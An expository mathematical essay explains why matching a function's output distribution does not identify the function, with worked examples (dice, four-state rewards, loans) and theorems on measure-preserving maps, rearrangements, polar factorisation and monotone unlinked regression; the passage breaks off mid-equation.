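# Why matching a distribution of outputs does not recover the true function

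## Fitting a function when only its output distribution is known

Most methods for fitting a function to data start from pairs of an input x and its output y, and look for a function f that turns each x into something close to its y. Sometimes, though, we have the inputs and either a separate set of outputs or only the proportions in which outputs occur, with no record of which output came from which input. A common substitute is distribution matching, which means choosing f so that its outputs have the same distribution as the real ones. A function can match that distribution exactly and still give the wrong output for every input. Statisticians, people who build image-translation software and people who try to infer rewards from behaviour have all run into this problem, mostly under different names.

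Inputs and outputs can be unpaired for ordinary reasons. Xu, Honda and colleagues (2019), in *Uncoupled Regression from Pairwise Comparison Data*, consider predicting people's salaries when the salary figures have been anonymised. Balabdaoui, Slawski and Steffani (2025), in *Identifiability in Unlinked Linear Regression*, describe predictors in one file and responses in another, with only names, dates or addresses to link them. Matching records this way is laborious and threatens privacy. The files may also come from separate surveys of the same population, in which case there is no true pairing to recover. A hospital may hold MR scans of some patients and CT scans of others. Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, study CycleGAN, a method that learns to turn one kind of image into another from such unpaired collections. Ratings can also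 be separated from the things rated. Haug, Ovinnikov and Bykovets (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Matching of Optimality Profiles*, propose asking an expert how ratings are spread over a set of demonstrations, because they believe this is much easier to obtain than a rating for each moment. Sometimes only a proportion is known, such as when a lender knows that borrowers repaid 70 per cent of a batch of loans but has no record of which ones.

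### The terms, with a die

Write μ for the distribution that the inputs come from. The push-forward distribution of f, written f_#μ, is the distribution of f(x) when x comes from μ. To find the probability it gives to a set B of outputs, collect all the inputs that f sends into B and take their probability under μ:

f_#μ(B) = μ(f⁻¹(B)).

Suppose a game pays 1 when a fair die lands on an even number and 0 when it lands on an odd one. Here μ gives each face probability 1/6, f is the payout rule, and the output distribution f_#μ gives 0 and 1 probability 1/2 each.

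A measure-preserving map is a map S from a space to itself that leaves a given distribution μ unchanged, so that S_#μ = μ. For example, relabelling each face x of the die as 7 − x preserves its distribution, because the relabelled die is still fair, but relabelling every face as 6 does not. If S is also invertible, it is a measure-preserving automorphism. Some measure-preserving maps aren't invertible. If you pick a number uniformly between 0 and 1, double it and keep only the fractional part, the result is again uniform, but 0.2 and 0.7 both become 0.4. Continuous distributions also have many automorphisms. *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, 2026) uses the reflection x → 2m − x, which preserves any normal distribution with mean m, and Moriakov and colleagues give the example of rotations, which preserve a spherical Gaussian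 in several dimensions.

Pre-composition transforms the input first, replacing f by f∘S. If S swaps faces 1 and 2 of the die, the new game pays on 1, 4 and 6. This is a different game, but it still pays half the time. The output distribution stays the same whenever S preserves μ, because f_#(S_#μ) = f_#μ. Post-composition transforms the output, replacing f by T∘f. With T(y) = 1 − y, the game pays on odd numbers instead of even ones, again half the time. With T(y) = 2y, it pays 2 on even numbers, which changes the payout distribution. So the distributions still match after post-composition only if T preserves the distribution of the outputs.

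The match set contains every function whose push-forward distribution equals the target distribution, usually written ν. For a target of half zeros and half ones, it contains the 20 rules that pay on exactly three of the die's six faces. Permuting the faces before applying the true rule can produce all 20, while transforming the payout afterwards can produce only two of them, the true rule and its opposite.

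A function is identifiable from some kind of data if unlimited data of that kind determine it uniquely. The definition assumes unlimited data because the difficulty does not come from small samples. With another million recorded payouts, we could estimate the half more precisely, but the same 20 rules would still fit the data.

How large the match set is depends on the inputs as well as on the function, and linear functions show this with very little algebra. Balabdaoui and colleagues consider an output Y with the same distribution as a weighted sum of the inputs, plus noise of known distribution. (For the usual kinds of noise they show that the noise makes no difference to which weights fit, so it can be left out.) They speak of strong identifiability if only one set of weights fits, of weak identifiability if finitely many do, and of non-identifiability if infinitely many do. All three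 cases arise for the same true function, Y = X₁ + X₂, with independent inputs:

- Let X₁ and X₂ both be normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Then aX₁ + bX₂ is normal with mean 0 and variance a² + b², so every pair of weights with a² + b² = 2 fits. The match set is a whole circle.
- Let X₁ be exponential with mean 1 (and so variance 1) and leave X₂ alone. The mean of the sum is now a, which forces a = 1, and the variance then forces b = 1 or b = −1. Both fit, since a normal distribution centred on zero looks the same after a change of sign.
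- Now shift X₂ so that its mean is 1. The mean requires a + b = 2 and the variance requires a² + b² = 2, and only a = b = 1 satisfies both.

The learner's method is the same each time. The symmetry of the inputs is what changes.

Even when data don't determine a function uniquely, they may determine it "up to" some class of changes, meaning that the remaining candidates differ only by those changes. A lemma in *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) considers two continuous distributions that each cover the whole real line. Exactly two smooth maps with smooth inverses carry the first distribution to the second, one increasing and the other decreasing. If the true map is known to be smooth with a smooth inverse, the distributions therefore determine it up to a choice of direction. Without that knowledge, infinitely many maps fit, because a map could also cut the line into pieces and rearrange them.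 *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) applies the phrase to rewards. A source of data determines a reward up to a set of transformations if two rewards produce the same data exactly when one of those transformations turns one reward into the other.

### Losses on pairs and losses on distributions

A loss is the number that a fitting procedure tries to make small. With paired data the usual choice is a pointwise loss, which compares f(x) with the y that belongs to that x and averages over the pairs. Squared error is the standard example, and multiplying it out shows where the pairing enters:

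E[(f(x) − y)²] = E[f(x)²] − 2 E[f(x)·y] + E[y²].

The learner can compute the first term from the inputs alone and the last from the outputs alone. Only the middle term depends on which y goes with which x. Xu and colleagues make this split for a wider family of losses (the Bregman divergences, which include squared error) and identify the corresponding term as the only problematic one. They also say that learning from unpaired data is impossible without further assumptions, and their method estimates the missing term from additional data, comparisons of the form "this person earns more than that one".

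Distribution matching drops the pointwise comparison altogether. Its loss has the form

L(f) = D(f_#μ, ν),

where D measures how far apart two distributions are. Three choices of D are common:

- The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
- The maximum mean discrepancy is the largest gap between the two distributions' averages of a test function, over a fixed class of test functions.
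- An adversarial discriminator is a second network, trained to tell outputs of f from real outputs, and the loss is high when it succeeds.

None of these depends on how inputs are paired with outputs, because D takes only two arguments, the distribution of computed outputs and the distribution of real ones, and neither contains x. In practice, a program computes f on a batch of inputs and compares the computed outputs with a batch of recorded ones. Shuffling either batch of outputs does not change the result.

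The Wasserstein distance also ignores which input each real output came from, even though computing it involves pairing computed outputs with real ones. For two equally long lists of numbers, one sorts both and averages the gaps between entries of the same rank. If f gives the highest output to the wrong input, this procedure still matches that output to the highest real value and records no error. An adversarial discriminator has a similar limit. One could show it inputs and outputs together, but training it would then require genuine input-output pairs, which the learner lacks.

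Haug and colleagues fit rewards with a Wasserstein loss. They write that objectives of this type generally have minima that are "far from unique". Their algorithm needs some additional supervision to choose among them.

### Four states and 24 perfect fits

Rewards are a useful test case because people use them to choose actions. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions, a state is a situation the decision-maker can be in. A reward function assigns each state a number that measures how good it is to be there, and some versions score actions as well. A policy gives the probability of taking each available action in each state. The usual aim is to find the policy that yields the most reward, so a mistake in the reward function can cause mistakes in behaviour.

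Suppose there are four equally likely states, A, B, C and D, with true rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The learner knows only that the states are equally likely and that each of the four rewards occurs once. The target distribution ν therefore puts probability 1/4 on each reward.

To match ν, a reward function must take each of the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 with probability 1/4, which means on exactly one state each. The 0 can go to any of four states, the 1 to any of the remaining three, the 2 to either of the remaining two, and the 3 to the last, which gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 functions with a distributional loss of exactly zero. Every other function has a positive loss, so these 24 are the whole match set. Each is the true reward function pre-composed with a permutation of the states, and each permutation is a series of swaps. Moriakov and colleagues note that swapping two points of equal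 mass preserves μ, and all four states here have equal probability. The data therefore determine the reward function only up to a permutation of the states, so they don't show which state has which reward.

Here are five of the 24. In each case, the policy is to go to the state with the highest learned reward.

| Learned reward at A, B, C, D | States right | Squared error | State chosen | True reward there |
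|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 0 | D | 3 |
| 1, 0, 2, 3 | 2 | 0.5 | D | 3 |
| 3, 1, 2, 0 | 2 | 4.5 | A | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3, 0 | 0 | 3 | C | 2 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 5 | A | 0 |

The squared errors range from 0 to 5, while the distributional loss is always zero. The variation in squared error comes entirely from the middle term of the expansion above. All 24 functions take the same four values, so E[f(x)²] and E[y²] are both 3.5 and the squared error is 7 − 2 E[f(x)·y].

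Suppose the learner ends up with one of the 24 functions at random. Each state receives its correct value with probability 1/4, so the expected number of correct states is 4 × 1/4 = 1. Of the 24 functions, 9 are correct on no states, 8 on one, 6 on two, none on exactly three (the fourth would then have to be correct too), and 1 on all four. The average squared error is 2.5. If the learner instead predicted the mean, 1.5, for every state, the squared error would be 1.25, half as much, even though a constant matches ν very badly. Without information about which state has which value, requiring the predictions to match the distribution makes them worse on average.

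Choosing the state with the highest learned value does no better, on average, than picking one at random without any data. Each of the four states has the learned value 3 in 6 of the 24 functions, so the chosen state is equally likely to be A, B, C or D. Its true reward averages (0 + 1 + 2 + 3)/4 = 1.5, while the best state has a reward of 3. The number of states a function gets right also doesn't reliably predict how good its choice will be. The functions in the second and third rows of the table both get two states right, but one leads to the best state and the other to the worst.

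The random draw is an assumption, and a real training procedure may not follow it. All 24 functions have the same loss, but the shape of the network or its starting point might favor some over others. Moriakov and colleagues suspect that network architecture has a major influence on which solution CycleGAN finds. The learner still cannot check the outcome against the data. In all 24 cases the learned reward at the chosen state is 3, whether the true reward there is 3 or 0.

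## Theorems on which functions share an output distribution

In the four-state example, permuting the states produced every function that matched the target's output distribution. The matching functions are harder to describe when inputs are continuous or have unequal probabilities. It is easy to prove that certain changes to a function preserve its output distribution, but whether those changes account for every match depends on how many inputs share each output.

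### Changing the inputs

Suppose S preserves μ. The function f∘S sends an input x into a set B of outputs exactly when S(x) lies in f⁻¹(B), so

(f∘S)_#μ(B) = μ(S⁻¹(f⁻¹(B))) = μ(f⁻¹(B)) = f_#μ(B).

The middle equality holds because S preserves the probability of every set of inputs, including f⁻¹(B). The argument works for any f, whether or not S is invertible and however the learner compares distributions, so every distributional loss is the same for f∘S as for f. This is true even when f fits badly, so the ambiguity is present from the start of training.

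A map S that does not preserve μ can still leave the output distribution unchanged, but only when f gives some inputs the same output. If f is one-to-one, every set of inputs is f⁻¹(B) for some B, so the equation forces S to preserve its probability. In the die game that pays on even faces, suppose S sends every even face to 2 and every odd face to 1. Faces 1 and 2 then each have probability 1/2, so S does not preserve μ, but the payoff for each original face is unchanged.

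### Changing the outputs

Whether a change to the outputs matters depends on the objective. Take first an objective with a fixed target ν. If f matches ν and T preserves ν, then

(T∘f)_#μ = T_#(f_#μ) = T_#ν = ν,

so T∘f matches too. With a normal target centred on zero, T(y) = −y reverses the sign of every output and the loss stays at zero. For an f that does not yet match, the loss may change. The map y → −y keeps all distances between outputs, so it also keeps the Wasserstein loss of an imperfect f. A map that preserves ν but stretches some distances and shrinks others can raise or lower that loss.

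Other objectives have no fixed target and compare the outputs of f on two collections of inputs. Suppose we want a score that separates healthy patients from sick ones, and we judge it by how different its distributions are in the two groups. Replacing f by T∘f now transforms both distributions at once, so T doesn't have to preserve either of them. One common way to compare them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, an information divergence that averages the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities:

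KL(ρ₁‖ρ₂) = Σ ρ₁(y) log(ρ₁(y)/ρ₂(y)).

If T is injective (never sends two different outputs to the same value), the new output T(y) has the same probabilities ρ₁(y) and ρ₂(y) that y had, so the sum defining the divergence has the same terms as before. We could replace the scores 0, 1 and 2 with 7, −3 and 100 without changing the divergence. For continuous scores, T rescales both densities by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio. The Wasserstein distance does not have this property, since doubling every score doubles it.

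An objective may also depend only on the order of the outputs, such as the probability that a random sick patient scores higher than a random healthy one. Applying a strictly increasing T to the outputs does not change that probability. A strictly decreasing T changes it from p to 1 − p if there are no ties, and a map that reorders the outputs in some other way can change it to almost any value.

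These objectives therefore constrain the function much less than matching a fixed target ν, which at least determines which values occur and how often. A score trained only to separate two groups, by Kullback–Leibler divergence or by order, has no meaningful units, and under the divergence its order has no meaning either.

### Continuous maps that preserve the target

For a fixed target, there are usually just two choices of T when outputs are single numbers and T is continuous and invertible. Suppose ν is atomless, meaning that no single output has positive probability, and has full support on an open interval, meaning that every smaller interval inside it has positive probability. Let F(y) be the probability that an output Y is at most y. Then F is continuous and strictly increasing on the interval, so it has an inverse F⁻¹. A continuous bijection T from the interval to itself must either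 increase throughout or decrease throughout.

- If T increases, then T(Y) ≤ T(y) exactly when Y ≤ y. Since T preserves ν, the first event has probability F(T(y)), and the second has probability F(y). They are equal, so T(y) = y.
- If T decreases, then T(Y) ≤ T(y) exactly when Y ≥ y. Now F(T(y)) = 1 − F(y), which gives T(y) = F⁻¹(1 − F(y)).

The second map is the quantile flip, which exchanges the 10th percentile with the 90th, the 25th with the 75th, and so on. It equals −y for a normal distribution centred on zero and 1 − y for the uniform distribution on [0,1]. For an exponential distribution with mean 1 it equals −ln(1 − e^(−y)), which exchanges 0.1 with about 2.35. *Causal Component Analysis* states the same result in its lemma about two maps between two distributions. If the direction in which the outputs should increase is also known, only the identity is left.

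Each of the conditions is needed. Adding 1/3 to a uniform output and wrapping around at 1 preserves the uniform distribution, but the map has a jump. The tent map y → 1 − |2y − 1| is continuous and also preserves the uniform distribution, but it isn't invertible. When outputs have two or more dimensions, many continuous invertible maps can preserve their distribution. For example, every rotation about the mean preserves a spherical Gaussian.

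When f is one-to-one, changing its outputs is equivalent to changing its inputs. If a map T preserves the distribution of f's outputs, then S = f⁻¹∘T∘f preserves the input distribution μ, and T∘f = f∘S. For example, if f(x) = 2x on [0,1], replacing each output y with 2 − y has the same effect as replacing each input x with 1 − x.

### Whether these changes produce every match

With finitely many inputs of unequal probability, applying measure-preserving changes of input to one matching function may not produce all the others. Suppose a lender has made four loans, of £40,000, £20,000, £10,000 and £10,000. Each borrower repaid either everything or nothing, and the lender knows only that a quarter of the money was lost. Picking a pound of the lent money at random selects the loans with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the target distribution gives "lost" probability 1/4. Two functions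 match it, one in which the £20,000 borrower defaulted and one in which both £10,000 borrowers did. The only nontrivial measure-preserving change of inputs swaps the two £10,000 loans, which leaves both functions unchanged. Exchanging the outputs "lost" and "repaid" doesn't help either, because it would raise the probability of "lost" to 3/4. No symmetry of the problem therefore turns one match into the other, and a lender who picks the wrong one is wrong about three of the four loans.

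Continuous inputs can be cut up and rearranged much more freely, and for them John Ryff's rearrangement theorem gives a fuller answer. The idea is to sort the outputs. The decreasing rearrangement of f is the function

f*(t) = sup{λ : μ(f > λ) > t},

which for t = 0.1 is the level that separates the top tenth of the outputs from the rest. It depends on f only through the output distribution, so every function in the match set has the same f*. By Ryff's theorem, which *Abstract Lorentz spaces and Köthe duality* (2018) gives for a finite interval, any non-negative f on [0,1] has the form

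f = f*∘σ

for some measure-preserving σ. (For functions with negative values, first apply a strictly increasing map such as the exponential, then undo it.) If no output value has positive probability, σ(x) is simply the share of inputs whose output is higher than that of x. Where many inputs tie, one spreads their ranks evenly over the places that they occupy.

Every match f is therefore the sorted function f* with a measure-preserving change of inputs σ, so pre-composing f* with such maps produces the whole match set. Pre-composing another match may not. Caffarelli and Soria-Carro (2021), in *On a family of fully nonlinear integro-differential operators*, note that σ is not invertible in general, and that there may be no measure-preserving ψ with f* = f∘ψ.

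### The doubling map

The functions f(x) = x and g(x) = 2x mod 1 on [0,1] have the same output distribution when their inputs are uniform. The outputs of f are uniform because f returns its input, and those of g are uniform because g is measure-preserving. This g is the earlier example of a measure-preserving map that isn't invertible. Getting from f to g is easy, since composing f with the map g gives f∘g = g.

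To go the other way, we would need a measure-preserving S with g(S(x)) = x for almost every x. Suppose such an S exists. It takes almost every value in [0,1], because any set it misses has probability zero under S_#μ, which equals μ. So for almost every y below 1/2, there are distinct a and b with S(a) = y and S(b) = y + 1/2. But g takes the same value at y and y + 1/2, so a = g(S(a)) = g(S(b)) = b, a contradiction.

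Transforming the outputs as well would not turn g into f. For any T, T∘g also takes the same value at y and y + 1/2, so the same argument rules out T∘g∘S = f. The functions f and g have the same distributional loss, but a learner who found g and then listed every function reachable from it by symmetries would never list f.

Invertible changes of input can still bring g as close to f as we like. To construct one, we cut [0, 1] into n equal pieces. We move the left half of the k-th piece to the k-th of n equal slots in [0, 1/2], and its right half to the k-th of n equal slots in [1/2, 1]. Every half-piece and every slot has length 1/(2n), so the resulting map Sₙ preserves lengths and is an automorphism. Applying g then stretches each half-piece over the whole piece it came from, so g(Sₙ(x)) differs from f(x) = x by at most 1/(2n). With 50 pieces, the error is at most 0.01.

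*Extension of monotone operators and Lipschitz maps* (2023) contains a general version. If a closed set of functions (one that includes its own limits) is unchanged by invertible measure-preserving changes of input, then along with each function it contains every other function with the same distribution. For atomless inputs, the whole match set therefore consists of the functions f∘S, where S is such a change of input, and their limits. The result can fail when the inputs have atoms, as in the loan example. Sₙ also cuts the interval into 2n pieces, so a learner restricted to smooth functions may be unable to use it.

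### Counting how many inputs share an output

Vladimir Rokhlin found the exact condition for two functions f and g to differ only by an automorphism, which is an invertible change of inputs that preserves their distribution. Vershik and Haböck (2018) state his theorem in *On the classification problem of matrix distributions of measurable functions*. The multiplicities of an output z under f are the positive probabilities of individual inputs given that f(x) = z, listed from largest to smallest. An automorphism S with f = g∘S exists if and only if the pair consisting of an output and its list of multiplicities has the same distribution for f as for g.

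For f(x) = x, the output determines the input, so every list is (1). For the doubling map, each output z is equally likely to have come from z/2 or (z+1)/2, so every list is (1/2, 1/2). The two functions have the same output distribution but different lists, so by the theorem no invertible change connects them. The tent map 1 − |2x − 1| also has the lists (1/2, 1/2), so an invertible change must connect it with the doubling map. Reflecting the upper half of the interval and leaving the lower half alone is one such change. In the loan example, the list for "lost" is (1) if the £20,000 borrower defaulted and (1/2, 1/2) if the other two did. The list for "repaid" is (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) in the first case and (2/3, 1/3) in the second.

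If f and g are both one-to-one, all the lists are (1), and the functions are the same up to relabeling the inputs whenever their output distributions match. In that case, S = g⁻¹∘f preserves μ and f = g∘S. Vershik (2023) calls this case obvious in *Classification of measurable functions of several variables and matrix distributions*. In *On classification of measurable functions of several variables*, Vershik (2012) expresses the same fact by saying that a one-to-one function is equivalent to the identity function on its own outputs.

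The one-to-one case arises in generative models, which produce an observation by applying a function to an unobserved "latent" variable. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2023), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, assume that the candidate functions are injective and have the same range. Under these assumptions, and with the latent distribution fixed, two functions f_a and f_b give the same distribution of observations exactly when f_b⁻¹∘f_a preserves the latent distribution. In factor analysis, where the functions are linear and the latent variables are standard normal, the maps that preserve it include rotations. Xi and Bloem-Reddy write that dropping injectivity would "require a substantially different theory". The doubling map, for example, is not injective, so it has no inverse to use in this condition.

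At the other extreme, no individual input has positive probability once we know the output. All the lists are then empty, so again any two such functions with the same output distribution differ by an invertible relabelling of inputs. *Approximation of the random inertial manifold of singularly perturbed stochastic wave equations* (2012) uses this case to connect two random variables that have the same distribution. It is also the usual case when inputs have several continuous features and the output is a single number that varies smoothly with them, since each output then comes from a curve or surface of inputs. The match set of such a function also contains functions that no invertible relabelling can turn into it. For example, on a unit square with uniform inputs, the first coordinate has a uniform distribution, and so does the number we get by interleaving the decimal digits of the two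 coordinates. Interleaving is one-to-one apart from a set of probability zero, and the first coordinate is not, so no invertible relabelling turns one into the other.

### Outputs with several components

Vectors have no natural order from smallest to largest, so Ryff's sorted function has no direct counterpart when outputs have several components. Yann Brenier replaced it with the gradient of a convex function. In one dimension, such a gradient is an increasing function, so it is again a sorted function.

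Let inputs be uniform on a bounded region of d-dimensional space, and let F send each of them to a d-dimensional vector with finite mean square. Brenier's theorem also requires F to be non-degenerate, meaning that the inputs that F sends into any set of volume zero have total probability zero. (A map that sends a whole region to one point fails this.) Then F has a unique polar factorisation

F = ∇u∘M,

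where u is convex and M preserves the distribution of the inputs. *On a Neural Implementation of Brenier's Polar Factorization* (2024) gives the short calculation that matters here. Writing ρ for the input distribution, F_#ρ = ∇u_#(M_#ρ) = ∇u_#ρ. So ∇u transports the inputs to the same output distribution as F does. There is only one gradient of a convex function that does so, and every function in the match set therefore has the same ∇u. The matches differ only in M.

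For a linear example, let inputs be uniform on the unit disc and let F(x₁, x₂) = (−2x₂, x₁). Then M is a quarter turn, which sends (x₁, x₂) to (−x₂, x₁), and ∇u doubles the first coordinate, with u = x₁² + x₂²/2. The outputs fill an ellipse twice as long as it is wide. A learner can work out the stretch from the ellipse but not the quarter turn, because any other rotation, reflection or area-preserving rearrangement of the disc before the stretch gives the same output distribution.

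In Brenier's factorisation of F, the factor M is the measure-preserving map closest to F in mean square (*Optimal Transport, Convection, Magnetic Relaxation and Generalized Boussinesq equations*, 2008). The other factor, ∇u, is the optimal map for squared transport distance, as *Measure preserving maps with bounded total variation* (2026) recalls, so it moves the inputs less than any other function in the match set. That makes ∇u a convenient choice, but the output distribution is no evidence that the true function moves its inputs as little as possible.

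A degenerate F still has a corresponding ∇u, which depends only on F's output distribution, but F may have no polar factorisation. *Non-existence of polar factorisations and polar inclusion of a vector-valued mapping* (2007) addresses this case.

### How far apart two matches can be

Two functions with the same output distribution can be very different as predictions. If the distribution has variance v, and f and g have correlation r over the inputs, then

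E[(f(x) − g(x))²] = 2v(1 − r).

For uniform outputs on [0,1] the variance is 1/12. With f(x) = x as the true function, this gives:

| Function with uniform outputs | Correlation with f | Mean squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 |
| 2x mod 1 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| 1 − \|2x − 1\| | 0 | 1/6 |
| 1 − x | −1 | 1/3 |

Always guessing 1/2 gives an error of 1/12. The doubling map does no better, even though its correlation with the truth is 1/2. An uncorrelated match has twice the error of the constant guess, as a random match does in the four-state example, and the reversed match has four times the error.

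No match can be further from f(x) = x than 1 − x is. Caffarelli and Soria-Carro prove a lower bound to go with a classical upper bound of Hardy and Littlewood. On [0,1], with f_* for the increasing rearrangement, the two bounds for non-negative functions are

∫ f_*(t) g*(t) dt ≤ ∫ f(x) g(x) dx ≤ ∫ f*(t) g*(t) dt.

The average product of f and g is largest when they rise and fall together, and smallest when one falls as the other rises. Two functions in the same match set reach the upper bound when they are equal. If the output distribution is atomless, they reach the lower bound when g is f followed by the quantile flip. This flip, the second of the two continuous output changes found above, therefore gives the worst possible match.

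The error of the worst match depends on the shape of the target distribution. The correlation can reach −1 only if the distribution is symmetric. For an exponential target with mean 1, the flip gives a correlation of 1 − π²/6, or about −0.64, and a mean squared difference of π²/3, or about 3.29, compared with 4 if the correlation were −1. The long upper tail prevents a perfect reversal because the distribution has no equally long lower tail to exchange it with.

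The natural way to compare two yes-or-no functions with the same output distribution is to measure how often they disagree. Suppose borrowers repaid 70 per cent of a large batch of loans. A function that marks the correct number of loans as defaults, but chooses them independently of the truth, is wrong on 42 per cent of the loans. In the worst case, it marks an entirely different 30 per cent as defaults and is wrong on 60 per cent. Predicting that every loan was repaid would be wrong on only 30 per cent. If half the loans had defaulted, the worst function with the correct distribution would be wrong on every loan.

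### Functions of two inputs

Many functions depend on a pair of inputs, such as the distance between two places or the rating f(x, y) that viewer x gives film y. For these functions, we can record more than how often each output occurs. We draw viewers x₁, x₂, … and films y₁, y₂, … independently at random and fill in an infinite table whose entry in row i and column j is f(xᵢ, yⱼ). The joint distribution of all the entries is the matrix distribution of f.

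For a function of one input, Vershik and Haböck point out that the joint distribution of f(x₁), f(x₂), … adds no information, because these values are independent draws from the output distribution. In a table, the entries in one row all involve the same viewer, and the dependence between them is informative. With uniform inputs on [0,1], for example, the functions x + y mod 1 and x both have uniform outputs, so the distribution of a single entry is the same for both. The joint distribution of two entries from the same row is different, because the entries are always equal for the function x and almost never equal for x + y mod 1.

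Relabelling still has no effect on the matrix distribution, because if S and T are measure-preserving changes of the viewers and the films, the points S(xᵢ) and T(yⱼ) are again independent random draws, and so f(S(x), T(y)) has the same matrix distribution as f. Vershik and Haböck prove a converse for functions they call pure. A function is pure if, apart from a set of probability zero, no two viewers give the same ratings to almost all films and no two films get the same ratings from almost all viewers. If two pure functions have the same matrix distribution, invertible measure-preserving changes of the viewers and the films turn one into the other.

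The proof rebuilds the function from a single table. Since f is pure, a viewer's ratings of infinitely many random films form a fingerprint that almost surely differs from everyone else's. The frequencies of fingerprints among the rows give the distribution of viewers, and the columns give the distribution of films in the same way. The frequencies and values of the entries then fix the rating for each pair of fingerprints. A typical table leads to the same function whichever of the two original functions generated it, but only up to relabelling, because the table doesn't show which viewer or film each fingerprint belongs to.

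The converse fails without purity. The functions x + y mod 1 and x + 2y mod 1 have the same matrix distribution, because the doubling map sends a uniform y to a uniform 2y mod 1. The first function is pure, but in the second, y and y + 1/2 always give the same column, and no invertible relabelling can change that.

Vershik's 2023 paper is more cautious than his work with Haböck, stating the recovery theorem only for pure functions with no symmetries of their own. For other pure functions, it holds that the comparison must also account for how shifts of the rows and columns act on the table. Its example is x + y mod 1, where it claims that the table determines each x and y. This can't be quite right, because adding the same number to every x and subtracting it from every y, modulo 1, leaves all the entries unchanged. The table therefore determines the inputs only up to such a shift. That fits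 a corollary by Vershik and Haböck, under which almost every table of a pure function determines its inputs if and only if the function has no such symmetry. The function can still be recovered up to relabelling, since their completeness proof does not need the inputs to be uniquely determined.

The best-known case is Mikhail Gromov's proof that the joint distribution of all distances between randomly drawn points determines a space and the distribution of points in it, up to a relabelling of the points that preserves distances and probabilities. *Asymptotic theory of path spaces of graded graphs and its applications* (Vershik, 2018) states the theorem for separable metric spaces in which every open region has positive probability. Vershik notes that Gromov's proof used moments, while his own needs little more than the ergodic theorem, by which long-run frequencies in a typical sample equal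 probabilities. For example, we could draw an accurate map of a country from the distances between infinitely many unnamed random places in it, though the map might be a mirror image and would have no place names.

Graph theorists have a similar result for graphons, symmetric functions W(x, y) that give the chance of a link between points of types x and y in a very large network. They treat two graphons as equivalent if relabelling the types can make the difference between them arbitrarily small. *Graphon Colourings and Limits of Graph Partitions* (2026) recalls a theorem that if W₁ and W₂ on [0,1] are equivalent, there are measure-preserving maps φ₁ and φ₂ for which W₁(φ₁(x), φ₁(y)) = W₂(φ₂(x), φ₂(y)) almost everywhere. Neither map has to be invertible, and relabelling only one of the graphons may not be enough. *Graphons, cut norm and distance, couplings and rearrangements* (2010) calls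 the relabelled graphon a "rearrangement" when the map is a measure-preserving bijection and a "pull-back" in the general case.

Keeping the viewers' labels removes the ambiguity about which viewer is which. Vershik's 2012 paper considers two functions that agree, for every group of named viewers, on the joint distribution of that group's ratings of a random film. If the functions are pure, they can differ only by a measure-preserving relabelling of the films. We would then know how the viewers' tastes compare, but not which films they liked.

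## Theorems on what extra information makes the function unique

A learner who knows something about f besides its output distribution can often rule out most of the match set, and sometimes every function in it except f. Uniqueness theorems exist for four kinds of knowledge: the general shape of f, its output distributions for several input distributions, its outputs at a few inputs, and comparisons between pairs of outputs.

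### Functions that only increase

Suppose inputs and outputs are single numbers and f is increasing. A random input X is then at most x exactly when f(X) is at most f(x), so F_μ(x) = F_ν(f(x)), where F_μ and F_ν give the probability that an input or an output is at most a given value. Solving for f gives

f = F_ν⁻¹∘F_μ.

An increasing f sends the median input to the median output, the 90th percentile to the 90th percentile, and so on. For inputs uniform on [0,1] and exponential outputs with mean 1, F_μ(x) = x and F_ν(y) = 1 − e^(−y), so f(x) = −ln(1 − x). A decreasing f sends the 90th percentile to the 10th, and the same calculation gives f(x) = −ln x. At x = 0.9 the increasing function is about 2.30 and the decreasing one about 0.11. Knowing that f is monotone but not in which direction therefore leaves two candidates. They assign the output quantiles in opposite order, so they are as far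 apart as two functions with this output distribution can be.

Balabdaoui, Doss and Durot (2021) prove in *Unlinked Monotone Regression* that uniqueness holds for all non-decreasing functions, including those with jumps and flat stretches, when the inputs have a continuous distribution. Monotonicity can also help when there are only a few discrete inputs. In the loan example, if only the £20,000 borrower had defaulted, default would have risen and then fallen as loan size increased. A lender who knows that default either only rises or only falls with loan size can conclude that the two £10,000 borrowers defaulted, even without knowing which of the two patterns holds.

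The data cannot confirm that f is monotone. When inputs have a continuous distribution, the formula always produces an increasing function that matches ν perfectly, even if f is not increasing. If the true function is the tent map 1 − |2x − 1| and the inputs are uniform, the formula gives f(x) = x. The assumption of monotonicity has to come from knowledge of the subject, for example that people with higher wages spend more on housing.

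With several inputs and outputs, the corresponding assumption is that f is the gradient of a convex function. Every function that matches the output distribution has the same ∇u in Brenier's factorisation, so under this assumption f must be ∇u. For example, if the inputs are standard normal and f(x) = Ax, the outputs are normal with covariance C = AAᵀ. Every matrix C^(1/2)Q, with Q a rotation or reflection, gives this covariance. But Ax is the gradient of a convex function only when A is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, and C^(1/2) is the only such matrix whose square is C. Balabdaoui and colleagues mention in their 2025 paper on linear functions that Slawski and Sen used transport maps to extend monotone regression without paired inputs and outputs to several dimensions.

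This condition is harder to justify than monotonicity in one dimension, because it depends on how we pair the output coordinates with the input coordinates. The identity map in the plane satisfies it, but recording the two outputs in the opposite order gives the map (x₁, x₂) → (x₂, x₁), which does not. The condition makes most sense when inputs and outputs are the same quantities, such as the same measurements before and after a treatment.

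### What noise does to sorting

House prices do not depend on wages alone, so a more realistic model is y = f(x) + noise. Without pairs, the obvious method is to sort the wages, sort the prices and match them by rank. If there is no noise, this recovers f exactly, but with noise it can give the wrong function however much data we have. Suppose the inputs are standard normal, f(x) = x, and the noise is normal with variance 1. The outputs then have variance 2, and sorting gives the function √2·x, which is about 41 per cent too steep.

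Rigollet and Weed (2018), in *Uncoupled isotonic regression via minimum Wasserstein deconvolution*, find a method that does converge to f. (Isotonic regression means fitting a non-decreasing function to noisy data.) For each candidate g, they take the distribution of g(x), add the known noise distribution to it, and measure the Wasserstein distance to the observed outputs. They choose the g with the smallest distance. This works because, for two non-decreasing functions f and g,

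‖f − g‖_p = W_p(f_#μ, g_#μ),

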